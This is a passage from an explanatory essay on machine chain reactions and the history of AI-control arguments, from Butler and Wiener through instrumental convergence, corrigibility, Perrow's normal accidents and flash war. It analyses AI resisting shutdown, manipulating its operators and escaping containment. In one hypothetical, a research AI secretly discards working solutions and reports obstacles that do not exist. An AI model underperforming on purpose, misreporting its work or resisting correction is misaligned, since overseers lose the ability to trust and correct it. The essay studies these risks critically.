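# Runaway machines: early warnings, the chance of a catastrophic chain reaction, and the pace of AI risk discussion

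## What a chain reaction among machines is

People have long asked whether machines acting on their own could start something that grows faster than people can stop it. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI) (Critch and Russell, 2023), traces this worry from the writer Samuel Butler in 1863 to the computer scientist Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the 1960s, I. J. Good added the idea that machines might rapidly improve themselves. In the summer of 2026, researchers were alarmed by bots that had gotten onto the internet and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026).

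An autonomous machine is one that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Even a program that reprices goods in an online shop every night meets this definition. So does an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), gives the web browser as an example of such a tool and adds that people have less control over what agents do. As a result, people find it harder to step in before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's account of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

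A chain reaction is a process in which each event causes further events of the same kind. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further events that one event causes. The term comes from nuclear physics. In the essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines k for the first nuclear reactor as the average number of neutrons from one splitting uranium atom that split another. The same arithmetic applies when a faulty file or a copied program takes the place of the neutron. Damping is anything that lowers k, such as the process running out of targets, an exchange halting trading, or a person shutting off the machine.

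### The arithmetic of k

Call the triggering event generation zero. On average it causes k events, those cause k² between them, and generation n holds kⁿ. When k is below 1 the generations shrink, and the total over all of them is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

One trigger leads to 10 events in total when k = 0.9 and to 100 when k = 0.99. When k is above 1, the total grows without limit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth generation has about 117 events and the hundredth has almost 14,000.

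These figures are averages, and individual chains vary widely. Suppose the number of further events that each event causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean k, the usual model for many small independent chances. At k = 0.99, about 37% of triggers then cause nothing further, and slightly more than half of chains end with two events or fewer, counting the trigger. The average of 100 comes from a few very long chains. At k = 1.1, a chain can grow without limit, but about 82% of triggers still die out by chance, and five in a row will do so 38% of the time. An operator who has watched five small incidents die out has therefore learned rather little about whether k is above or below 1.

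*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) applies this mathematics to AI agents that write code. In this model, an event is a software change that carries a fault, and the "branching ratio" R is the same quantity as k. R is the product of κ, roughly the number of further places that a faulty change can reach, and q, the chance that the fault gets across each link. The process therefore grows when q exceeds 1/κ. If a faulty change can reach five other places, the process grows when more than one fault in five gets past the checks. If it can reach fifty, the threshold is one in fifty. Code review and automatic testing lower q, while an agent that makes a failing test pass by matching the faulty code raises it.

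Agents may also be poor checks on each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's error as input. It also points out that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so one is less likely to catch another's mistakes. In the threshold model, this means a higher q, which testing either agent alone would not reveal.

No real process keeps k above 1 forever, since fuel or targets run out, but whether a chain reaction is harmless depends on where it stops. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book on the dangers of AI, makes this point in an imaginary dialogue. A sceptic argues that stacking uranium must be safe because every such process hits a limit, and is told that the limit need not be low.

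### Generation time and response time

How fast a process runs depends on its generation time, the interval between an event and the events it causes, and cannot be determined from k alone. The generation time matters mostly in comparison with how long people take to notice and act.

If k = 1.5, each generation lasts one minute, and people take half an hour to respond, the thirtieth generation will have about 190,000 events by the time anyone acts, and the running total will be about 575,000. If each generation lasts ten minutes, there will be only three generations in the same half hour, the last with three or four events. The table gives the number of events in the newest generation thirty minutes after a single trigger.

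| k | 10-minute generations | 5-minute generations | 1-minute generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 11 | 190,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 1.1 billion |

When k is close to 1, the neutron level in a reactor grows at a rate of (k − 1) divided by the generation time. A training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the example of a reactor with k = 1.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second. Its neutron level rises about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second. The formula gives a factor of 7 × 10⁸⁶ after a full second, but a real reactor would be destroyed before reaching that level.

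Real reactors are manageable because a few of the neutrons arrive late. In an example from the US Department of Energy's handbook, *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), 0.65% of neutrons appear after an average of 12.5 seconds. These late neutrons raise the average generation time from 0.00005 seconds to 0.0813, a factor of about 1,600, which gives operators time to keep control. Enrico Fermi relied on this in December 1942, when he ran the first reactor at k = 1.0006. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the reactor's radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut it down. At the same k without the late neutrons, the handbook's figures imply a doubling about seventeen times a second, though this is only a rough guide because the figures are for a different reactor.

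So Fermi's safety depended on a delay as well as a small k, and on knowing in advance how far he could go before the delay stopped helping. Software has no natural counterpart to the late neutrons, so somebody has to build the delay in, for instance by capping messages per hour or requiring a person to approve certain steps. Every such delay gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* says that the ways AI agents fail are not entirely new, but that the failures now happen faster and at greater scale, with fewer chances for people to catch them before they compound.

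Response times can shrink too. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, note that what counts as "fast" depends on the means of response, and that better technology and institutions may improve those means even as they produce faster threats. An automatic cut-off can act within milliseconds, but it must first recognise the problem, which is easy when a price has risen a thousandfold and much harder when a file contains a plausible error.

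### Three kinds of machine chain reaction

In the simplest kind of chain reaction, machines copy themselves. Some computer worms, for example, email themselves to everyone in a user's address book. Each new running copy is an event. If the average address book holds 200 names and one recipient in a hundred opens the attachment, k is 2. k falls as the worm reaches more people who already have it or have heard the warnings.

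In the second kind of chain reaction, called a cascade, the action or failure of one machine sets off actions or failures in others. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Michael Eisen, 2011) describes a small example that the biologist came across while his lab was shopping for a textbook. Two sellers were using pricing programs. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Neither program checked whether its price was reasonable. The price passed $23 million before someone noticed and one seller's copy went back to $106.23. Each repricing caused just one more, so the number of events did not grow, but their size did, and the threshold for growth was again a factor of 1. Neither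 program would have done anything odd next to a competitor with a fixed price, so inspecting one alone would not have revealed the fault.

In the third kind, machines improve machines. Engineers use today's computers to design chips for tomorrow's, which will help design the next ones. People still do part of the work in each round, and they set the pace. If machines did all of it, the result might be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Here an event is an improvement, and k is the number of further improvements of similar size that it makes possible.

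Writers on AI often compare this third kind to a nuclear pile. As Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, adding fissile material to a pile has little effect until it reaches a critical mass, after which the reaction far outpaces the people who assembled it. Perhaps adding intelligence to a pile of intelligence works the same way. Grace treats the jump in explosive power separately. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace attributes this jump to the gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions, and sees no obvious parallel in AI. The comparison with a pile supports the idea that a threshold could exist, but it doesn't show where the threshold would be or whether machine research has one at all.

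### From a large accident to an existential catastrophe

A chain reaction can do enormous damage without being an existential catastrophe, because the world can still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) similarly defines existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and includes a permanent dystopia among them.

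Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to see what separates the two. For a danger to end in extinction it has to get past three layers of defence: prevention, response, and the resilience of scattered survivors. The probability of extinction is the product

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global despite the response, and e the chance that a global catastrophe finishes everybody. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 1%, p comes to one in 2,000.

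A high k and a short generation time mostly raise g, but not automatically, because a cascade starts small and typically gives people more chances to stop it than, say, an asteroid does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that people can lose those chances if a cascade hinders cooperation, goes unrecognised for a long time, or runs too fast for any response. They also expect automation to create more large systems with no person in the loop. But e is a separate factor, and a fast cascade of pricing errors does not raise it.

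Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, studied that last step with two colleagues and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team asked whether an AI trying to exterminate humanity could succeed through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, and an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

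This seems right for a cascade of errors, which cannot search for communities that have cut themselves off. The finding is weaker evidence against a lasting loss of control, because the team deliberately studied only human extinction. On this point, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, and an AI could then take as long as it needed.

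Critch and Russell describe how machines could cause human extinction without any of them having it as an objective. In their fictional "production web", companies automate one after another to keep up with competitors, until a group of them can trade among themselves with no human input. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot stop it, while farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle. The story is interesting here because nothing in it happens too fast for people to react. It does require governments and boards to fail for years to agree on a shutdown, which a reader may reasonably doubt.

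A chain reaction threatens humanity's whole future only if it reaches nearly everyone and leaves the survivors unable to recover, or if it puts control where people can never take it back.

### Three views and five questions

There are roughly three views of the danger. The first is that machines could come to act in ways humans can't correct. The second is that the danger lies in linked automatic systems, which can fail in cascades even if every part works as designed. The third is that fears of runaway machines are misplaced. Much of the disagreement depends on five questions. Do failures that spread between machines, such as computer worms and market crashes, stop by themselves? Would machine self-improvement sustain itself? How have past warnings about technology turned out? Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe, as physicists in the 1940s tried to estimate the chance that a nuclear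 explosion would ignite the atmosphere? And has discussion of AI risk kept pace with the machines' development?

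## The view that machines could act beyond human correction

According to this view, people could build machines that they later cannot stop or redirect. Its early supporters gave different reasons. Samuel Butler thought people would come to rely on machines too heavily to give them up, while Alan Turing expected machines to become cleverer than people. Norbert Wiener worried that people would notice a machine's mistakes too late. More recent writers add that a machine with a goal may have a reason to keep people from interfering with it.

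### Butler, Turing and von Neumann

In June 1863 Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that machines had gone from the lever to the enormous steamship *Great Eastern* in far less time than animals take to change, with usefulness to people playing the part of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

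Butler thought that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build them. That dependence would end if machines could reproduce by themselves. Butler considered this possible, since people would want it to happen, and joked about two steam engines producing offspring. He ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

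Butler's tone is satirical, and his evolutionary argument has a gap. People made dogs tame through selection, so people who keep the machines that serve them best should end up with tame machines too. Butler never explains how the machines' interests would start to influence the selection. His remark about servitude holds up better because it doesn't require machines to be clever, fast or hostile. People can lose the power to switch machines off just by gradually coming to rely on them.

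Turing put the view more bluntly in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he presented on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes his prediction that once machines could think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good and von Neumann considered machines that design better machines, but Turing's conclusion requires only machines that learn. It also assumes that the more capable party ends up in charge. Turing did not defend this assumption, and it does not always hold, since ministers can dismiss employees cleverer than themselves.

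The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the modern computer, doubted that bans on dangerous technologies could work. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) covers nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate, and does not discuss a takeover by machines. But his reasons, which the blog post *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (Fabius Maximus, 2018) reprints, apply fairly well to a ban on dangerous machines. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can keep them apart for long. Military secrecy lasts perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last much longer. Any country that broke the ban might gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. A world that could set up such an authority would already have solved the international problems behind the danger. Von Neumann also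 doubted that industrial civilisation would accept the restraint until after a disaster.

This may be too gloomy. The editor of Fabius Maximus notes that nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected in the 1950s, even though few technologies offer a larger reward for abandoning shared restraint. But software is much easier to copy and hide than a bomb, which takes rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for.

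Von Neumann advised relying on a long sequence of small, correct decisions, which assumes that people will have time to make them. In the same essay, he observes that faster technology had mostly extended the area an operation covered without shortening the time it took, because human reactions and habits set the pace. War was becoming an exception, since even a minor nuclear invention might prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure. Wiener's argument, published five years later, is about what happens when machines take over the decisions and human reactions no longer set the pace anywhere.

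### Wiener's argument

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against a belief he often met among the general public, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does. His reply, drawn from different parts of the paper, is roughly as follows.

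1. A learning machine changes its own policy as it gains experience, so it comes to act in ways that its designers did not foresee.
2. Its designers and operators then lose their grasp of how it reaches its conclusions. They may work this out eventually, but perhaps not for years.
3. Within its own field, the machine acts much faster than people do.
4. To stop a machine in time, people need to know that something is going wrong, as well as having the power to stop it.
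5. People may therefore understand a mistake only after the damage is done.
6. If nobody can step in effectively once the machine has started, the result depends on the purpose that people gave it, including anything they forgot to mention.
7. So before they start it, they had better be quite sure that this purpose is the one they really want.

Nothing here requires a machine more intelligent than its makers, as Wiener points out. The core of the argument is a comparison of times. People can correct a machine if

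time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is permanent.

A machine can escape human correction when people need more time to understand and correct it than it takes to act. Faster machines leave people less time to intervene, but even a slow machine can escape correction if it is hard enough to understand.

Wiener's evidence that learning machines outrun their designers came from checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that scored each legal move on features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, then chose the move with the highest score. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener explains that such a program learns by going back over finished games and changing the weights on these features so that positions common in winning games score higher. Suppose, using Wiener's illustrative numbers, that the weights on command,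 mobility and pieces shift from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. A move that gains one unit of command used to score 9 and now scores 10. A move that gains one unit of mobility and two of pieces drops from 12 to 7. The program now chooses the first move over the second, although no programmer decided that it should.

After 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, Samuel's checkers program could beat him. Wiener overstated the result when he concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves, but it could still make only legal ones, and he could switch it off at any time. Wiener later reported that Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, beat the program again after some instruction and practice. The example still supports the narrower conclusion that someone can write every line of a program and not know what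 it will do next.

Wiener argues that an off switch is not enough, because people also need to know in time that they should use it. He compares this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which people may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. In his imagined example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any point in those six months, but did not know soon enough how much stock had built up.

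In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the words to stop it. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned before he found them in his master's library. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener adds that when the boy breaks the broom in half, both halves go on fetching water. This detail matters for chain reactions because the boy's attempt to stop the process doubles it.

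Wiener's most serious example is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. A learning machine needs experience, but Wiener notes that gathering enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. Programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games. If the rules for winning left out something that people care about, the machine might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. War games can also fail to resemble real war. Wiener writes that armies' games have always been behind the times and that nobody has experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. A perfectly stated purpose would not fix that, so in this example getting the purpose right is necessary but might not be enough.

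Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* to show how easily people leave something out. In the story, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Judging by the summaries in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, other fiction also raised some of these ideas early. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. The machines in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) exist "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". This purpose sounds entirely decent but turns out to be the wrong one, as the machines interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. In Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), two superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers takes control of the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a computer worm improves its own intelligence,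 gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Unlike any of Wiener's machines, P-1 works against the people who might stop it, though these stories are not evidence that such machines are possible.

Wiener came closest to this view when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, and Wiener thought they could not fully have both. He reasoned that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master. But the Greek had wants of his own, which slavery frustrated, and Wiener gives no reason to think a machine would have any. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another of his examples, floods the house but doesn't try to stop the boy from finding the words to halt it.

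### What the modern arguments add

In the 2000s, writers on AI supplied the missing reason for a machine to resist correction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes how they began to model machines as rational agents that choose whatever best serves their goals. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal gives such a machine some of the same secondary aims. It can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has reasons to acquire resources, improve its abilities and keep anyone from changing the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. Unlike Wiener's slave, such a machine needs no wants of its own to resist correction, because the goal people gave it already provides a reason.

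In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. It keeps its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for only one million paperclips, followed by a safe shutdown, would not necessarily help. The machine could never be completely certain of its count, so it would have a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into counting equipment. Wiener's bottle factory has the same kind of fault, but its owner can switch it off.

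Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence, by which he means something like skill at prediction and planning, can go with any goal. If he is right, a machine clever enough to do all this could still pursue paperclips as a goal, though it doesn't follow that bad goals are likely.

Giving a machine a score for being shut down may not make it *corrigible*, the word researchers use for a machine that its overseers can easily correct. Suppose a machine expects a score of 10 from finishing its task. If shutdown scores 0, the machine does better by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutdown scores 20, it does better by alarming people until they press the button. A shutdown score of 10 seems to remove both incentives, but it can reward taking large risks. Suppose the machine can also take a gamble that scores 20 or 0 with equal chances, for an average of 10.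 If it can force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly, it gets 20 or 10, for an average of 15. No shutdown score makes this machine corrigible. The numbers are invented, but Burden and colleagues report that Nate Soares and others found that these three problems arise in general.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a person decide, and the person stops the plan only if it is bad, the average is 6, so the machine does best by leaving the person able to switch it off.

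The benefit of letting a person decide depends on how good their judgement is. In this example, if the person judges plans correctly less than 60% of the time, the machine does better by ignoring them. The benefit also shrinks as the machine grows more confident in its plan. When the chance of a good plan is 99%, going ahead is worth 9.8 and letting a perfect judge decide is worth 9.9. So Russell's proposal works best when people understand the plan and can respond in time, which Wiener doubted they could do.

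In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares change Wiener's argument in a more basic way. Wiener wrote of the purpose that people put into the machine, but the developers of modern AI do not write a purpose into it in that sense. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system may end up with goals that nobody chose. People could then follow Wiener's advice, knowing exactly what they want and stating it completely, and still get a machine that pursues something else.

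These arguments are more precise than anything in Wiener, but they also assume more. Omohundro and Bostrom write about machines that consistently choose whatever maximises some score. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously behave like this, so general intelligence does not seem to require it. It is unclear whether highly capable machines will behave this way. The description fits an AI agent that pursues one target for months much better than it fits a program that answers a question and then stops, which would gain little by guarding its off switch.

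A machine could also escape correction without resisting being switched off. Suppose an AI model helping with research discards working solutions on some tasks and reports obstacles that don't exist. Its developers could still switch it off, but they see no reason to because they conclude from the poor results that the problem is hard.

The developers in this imaginary case lack the information that, on Wiener's account, people need in order to intervene, though speed plays no part. If the model openly refused the work, they could argue with it or retrain it, but they can't correct a shortfall they don't know about.

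### Does speed make the outcome irrecoverable?

The weakest point in the case is the move from "people can't keep up" to "people can't recover". Wiener was more careful about this than some of his successors, since he limited his conclusion to machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene before it is complete. Speed alone delays people's response but doesn't make the damage permanent. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner, but the rest of the world carries on, and the sorcerer comes home and stops the broom. Of Wiener's main examples, only the war machine could do irreparable damage, because of its nuclear weapons, which would be just as irrevocable if people launched them after long deliberation.

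People can also partly choose how fast a machine acts. A machine can think fast and still act slowly, as a chess program does when it examines millions of positions and then waits for its opponent to move. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 steps a minute and a person needs half a minute to check one. Checking every step would take 500 people. But if only one step in 1,000 is hard to undo, and the agent waits for approval only before those steps, one person can do the checking.

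But someone has to know in advance which steps those are. Wiener makes a similar point about failsafe devices, which steer a breakdown into a harmless form, like a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. They work against dangers that engineers already understand, but unrecognised dangers "do not bear a label on their face". People also told Wiener that they could always turn a learning machine off. He replies in *Cybernetics* that they could do so effectively only if they knew that the danger point had come.

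Pausing a machine gives people time to examine it, but how much that helps depends on what they can find out. Given a week, Samuel could presumably have worked out why his program had made a particular move. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, so after a week its developers may still not know why it acted as it did, and they will be under pressure to switch it back on.

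Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved in the process. In *God and Golem, Inc*, he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. For machine translation, he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's work until it needed little further help. Developers now train language models in a broadly similar way, using people's ratings of the models' answers. People who correct a machine regularly can adjust its purpose as they go, so the purpose does not have to be exactly right at the start. This works only as long as they can tell good work from bad.

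A sufficiently capable machine might also influence the people who could switch it off. In a 1970 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well and favours older people who aren't worried about losing their jobs, then later replaces them with robots. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that locking a superintelligent machine away would not work either. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the masters, and Vinge thought that over several such years the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that led to release.

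Vinge's example works only if the masters can't control how fast the prisoner thinks. People who control a machine's hardware can slow it down as much as they like, or stop it overnight while they consider its advice. Good's example is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on speed. At each step, someone accepts a recommendation at an ordinary human pace. But someone could also refuse at any step, and Good doesn't explain why nobody would.

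Competition is one possible explanation. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, C. Maxwell Cade described the dilemma of a government with a superhuman machine in 1966. Restricting the information the machine receives makes its advice worse, but lifting the restrictions more or less hands it control of the country. Cade expected governments to lift them anyway, for fear of losing to rivals who had already done so. Slowing a machine down has the same drawback, and von Neumann's point about bans applies again, since whoever breaks an agreement to run machines slowly gains the most.

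The other explanation, and the one Butler started with, is that people come to depend on the machines. In the "production web" that Critch and Russell imagine, people have years to act but still can't shut the companies down, because their own survival depends on them. Dependence explains a permanent loss of control better than speed does, but it develops more slowly, which gives people more chances to notice and change course.

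An outcome that unfolds quickly is irrecoverable only if the damage is permanent, the machine is hiding or resisting, or the people who could stop it are unwilling to. An operator can easily pause one machine in one building, but this becomes much harder once copies are running on computers the operator does not control, or once hospitals and power companies cannot work without the machine.

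## The view that linked automatic systems fail in cascades

On this view, fast automatic systems are dangerous when people link them so closely that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The machines don't need to be cleverer than people or to resist them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), writing about machine learning in autonomous weapons, point out that this kind of risk rests on fewer assumptions about future technology than the risk from superintelligence does, and so is nearer. The underlying theory comes from a sociologist who was writing about nuclear power.

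### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and summarises it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. Engineers add backups and alarms, which deal with most failures one at a time. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw and get past the safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that the accident follows from the way the system works, even if it happens very rarely.

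Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways operators can't easily see or predict. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has this property. An assembly line mostly doesn't, because a fault in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with one near the end. The other property is tight coupling, which leaves little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. Steps must happen in a fixed order, nobody can delay them, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. Perrow charted the two properties, with examples in each quarter of the chart.

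| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university often produces surprises, but there is usually time to find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision. People lack both understanding and time only in the top right quarter. In terms of Wiener's comparison of times, complexity lengthens the time people need to understand a fault, and tight coupling shortens the time until the damage is done.

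Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling favours central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and can respond at once. But only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small faults, so complexity favours local control. Perrow found no clear way to have both without redesigning the system and accepting some inefficiency.

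He was also sceptical of adding safety devices. Each device is one more part that can fail, and it can interact with all the others. A system of 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts. Adding five alarms increases the parts by a quarter, to 25, but the pairs by more than half, to 300. Most pairs never interact, and a good designer can keep a device separate from the rest, but alarms and cut-offs are deliberately connected to many other parts. One of the four failures that combined at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

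The publisher's page for *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, since tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown there. But in the encyclopedia entry, Perrow says Chernobyl was not truly a system accident, because the people involved made large, avoidable mistakes. He says the same of the space shuttle Challenger, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. So by his own account, his theory doesn't explain the best-known disasters of the years after his book came out.

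### Sagan on nuclear weapons and redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which draws on formerly classified archives, according to his publisher. Political leaders had set two conflicting requirements. The weapons always had to be ready, even after a devastating attack, and they could never go off by accident or without permission. In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan names three conditions that limit how safe such an organisation can be. Extra safety devices often bring hidden common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several safeguards at once. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. Members of the organisation also have interests of their own, which get in the way of learning from near-accidents. For example, an officer whose unit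 nearly caused a disaster has reasons to play it down.

Sagan later extended the point about backups to guards at nuclear sites, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra guards might make a site less secure if they introduce common-mode errors, if they shirk because they rely on one another, or if managers overcompensate by taking bigger risks because they feel safer.

If one guard misses one intruder in ten, two guards who work independently miss one in a hundred. If the second guard's presence makes both careless, the pair does worse than a single guard only when each misses more than about 32% of intruders (0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1), which means shirking would have to triple the error rate. In a common-mode failure, such as a power cut that disables every camera 1% of the time, adding cameras can't bring the failure rate below 1%, but it does no harm either. To do harm, a safeguard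 has to add a new danger, as a guard does by possibly being a thief's accomplice.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates adding guards to a simple security system, and its results support two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation shows that an effect can occur, but not how large it is at a real plant. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's argument proves only that planners should think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan accepts this, so his argument is best read as a warning against assuming that backups fail independently.

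### Flash war

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applies Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. Its author, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks how much damage a failing weapon could do before a person corrected it. Suppose a homing missile and a drone have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. The missile flies for less than five minutes towards a target that a person picked. It can hit one friendly radar before the operator stops firing. The drone hunts for radars by itself, and might stay in the air for a day and attack friendly radars until it runs out of missiles.

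Military systems, unlike power plants, also face an opponent. Each side keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how the two sides' machines will behave when they meet. The two sides also try to trick each other's machines. If one side's machines react faster, the other has a reason to keep up by taking people out of its own decisions. Scharre fears that the result could be a "flash war", in which opposing weapons escalate before commanders can act. He took the idea from flash crashes, the sudden falls in share prices that trading programs can worsen as they react to one another.

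The arithmetic is the same as for the two booksellers' pricing programs. Suppose one side's machines respond to each attack with 1.2 attacks on average, and the other side's respond with 0.9. The product is 1.08, so the fighting grows by 8% each round and doubles every nine rounds. Leaders have nine days before it doubles if a round takes a day, but only a minute and a half if a round takes ten seconds. Neither side can work out the product in advance, because each knows only its own number. This could happen even if both sides' machines did exactly what their makers intended, whereas Wiener worried about a war machine with a badly stated purpose.

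Stock exchanges deal with this problem using circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Battlefields have no such fail-safes, as Scharre notes in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania urges military leaders to learn from financial regulators, but an exchange can halt every trader at once, while an army that pauses alone may lose. Scharre proposes having a person approve each attack, which separates one attack from the next and so lowers k. This works only if the person exercises judgement, and incoming missiles can leave too little time for that. At least 30 countries already have defensive weapons that can fire without approval.

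A flash war would also be somewhat limited because the machines can fire only the missiles they carry. Its severity would depend largely on what people did after the first few minutes, and on whether the fighting had by then convinced them that a larger war had begun. Scharre is cautious about how likely any of this is, and in a later interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he still raises flash war as a question.

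### Groups of AI agents

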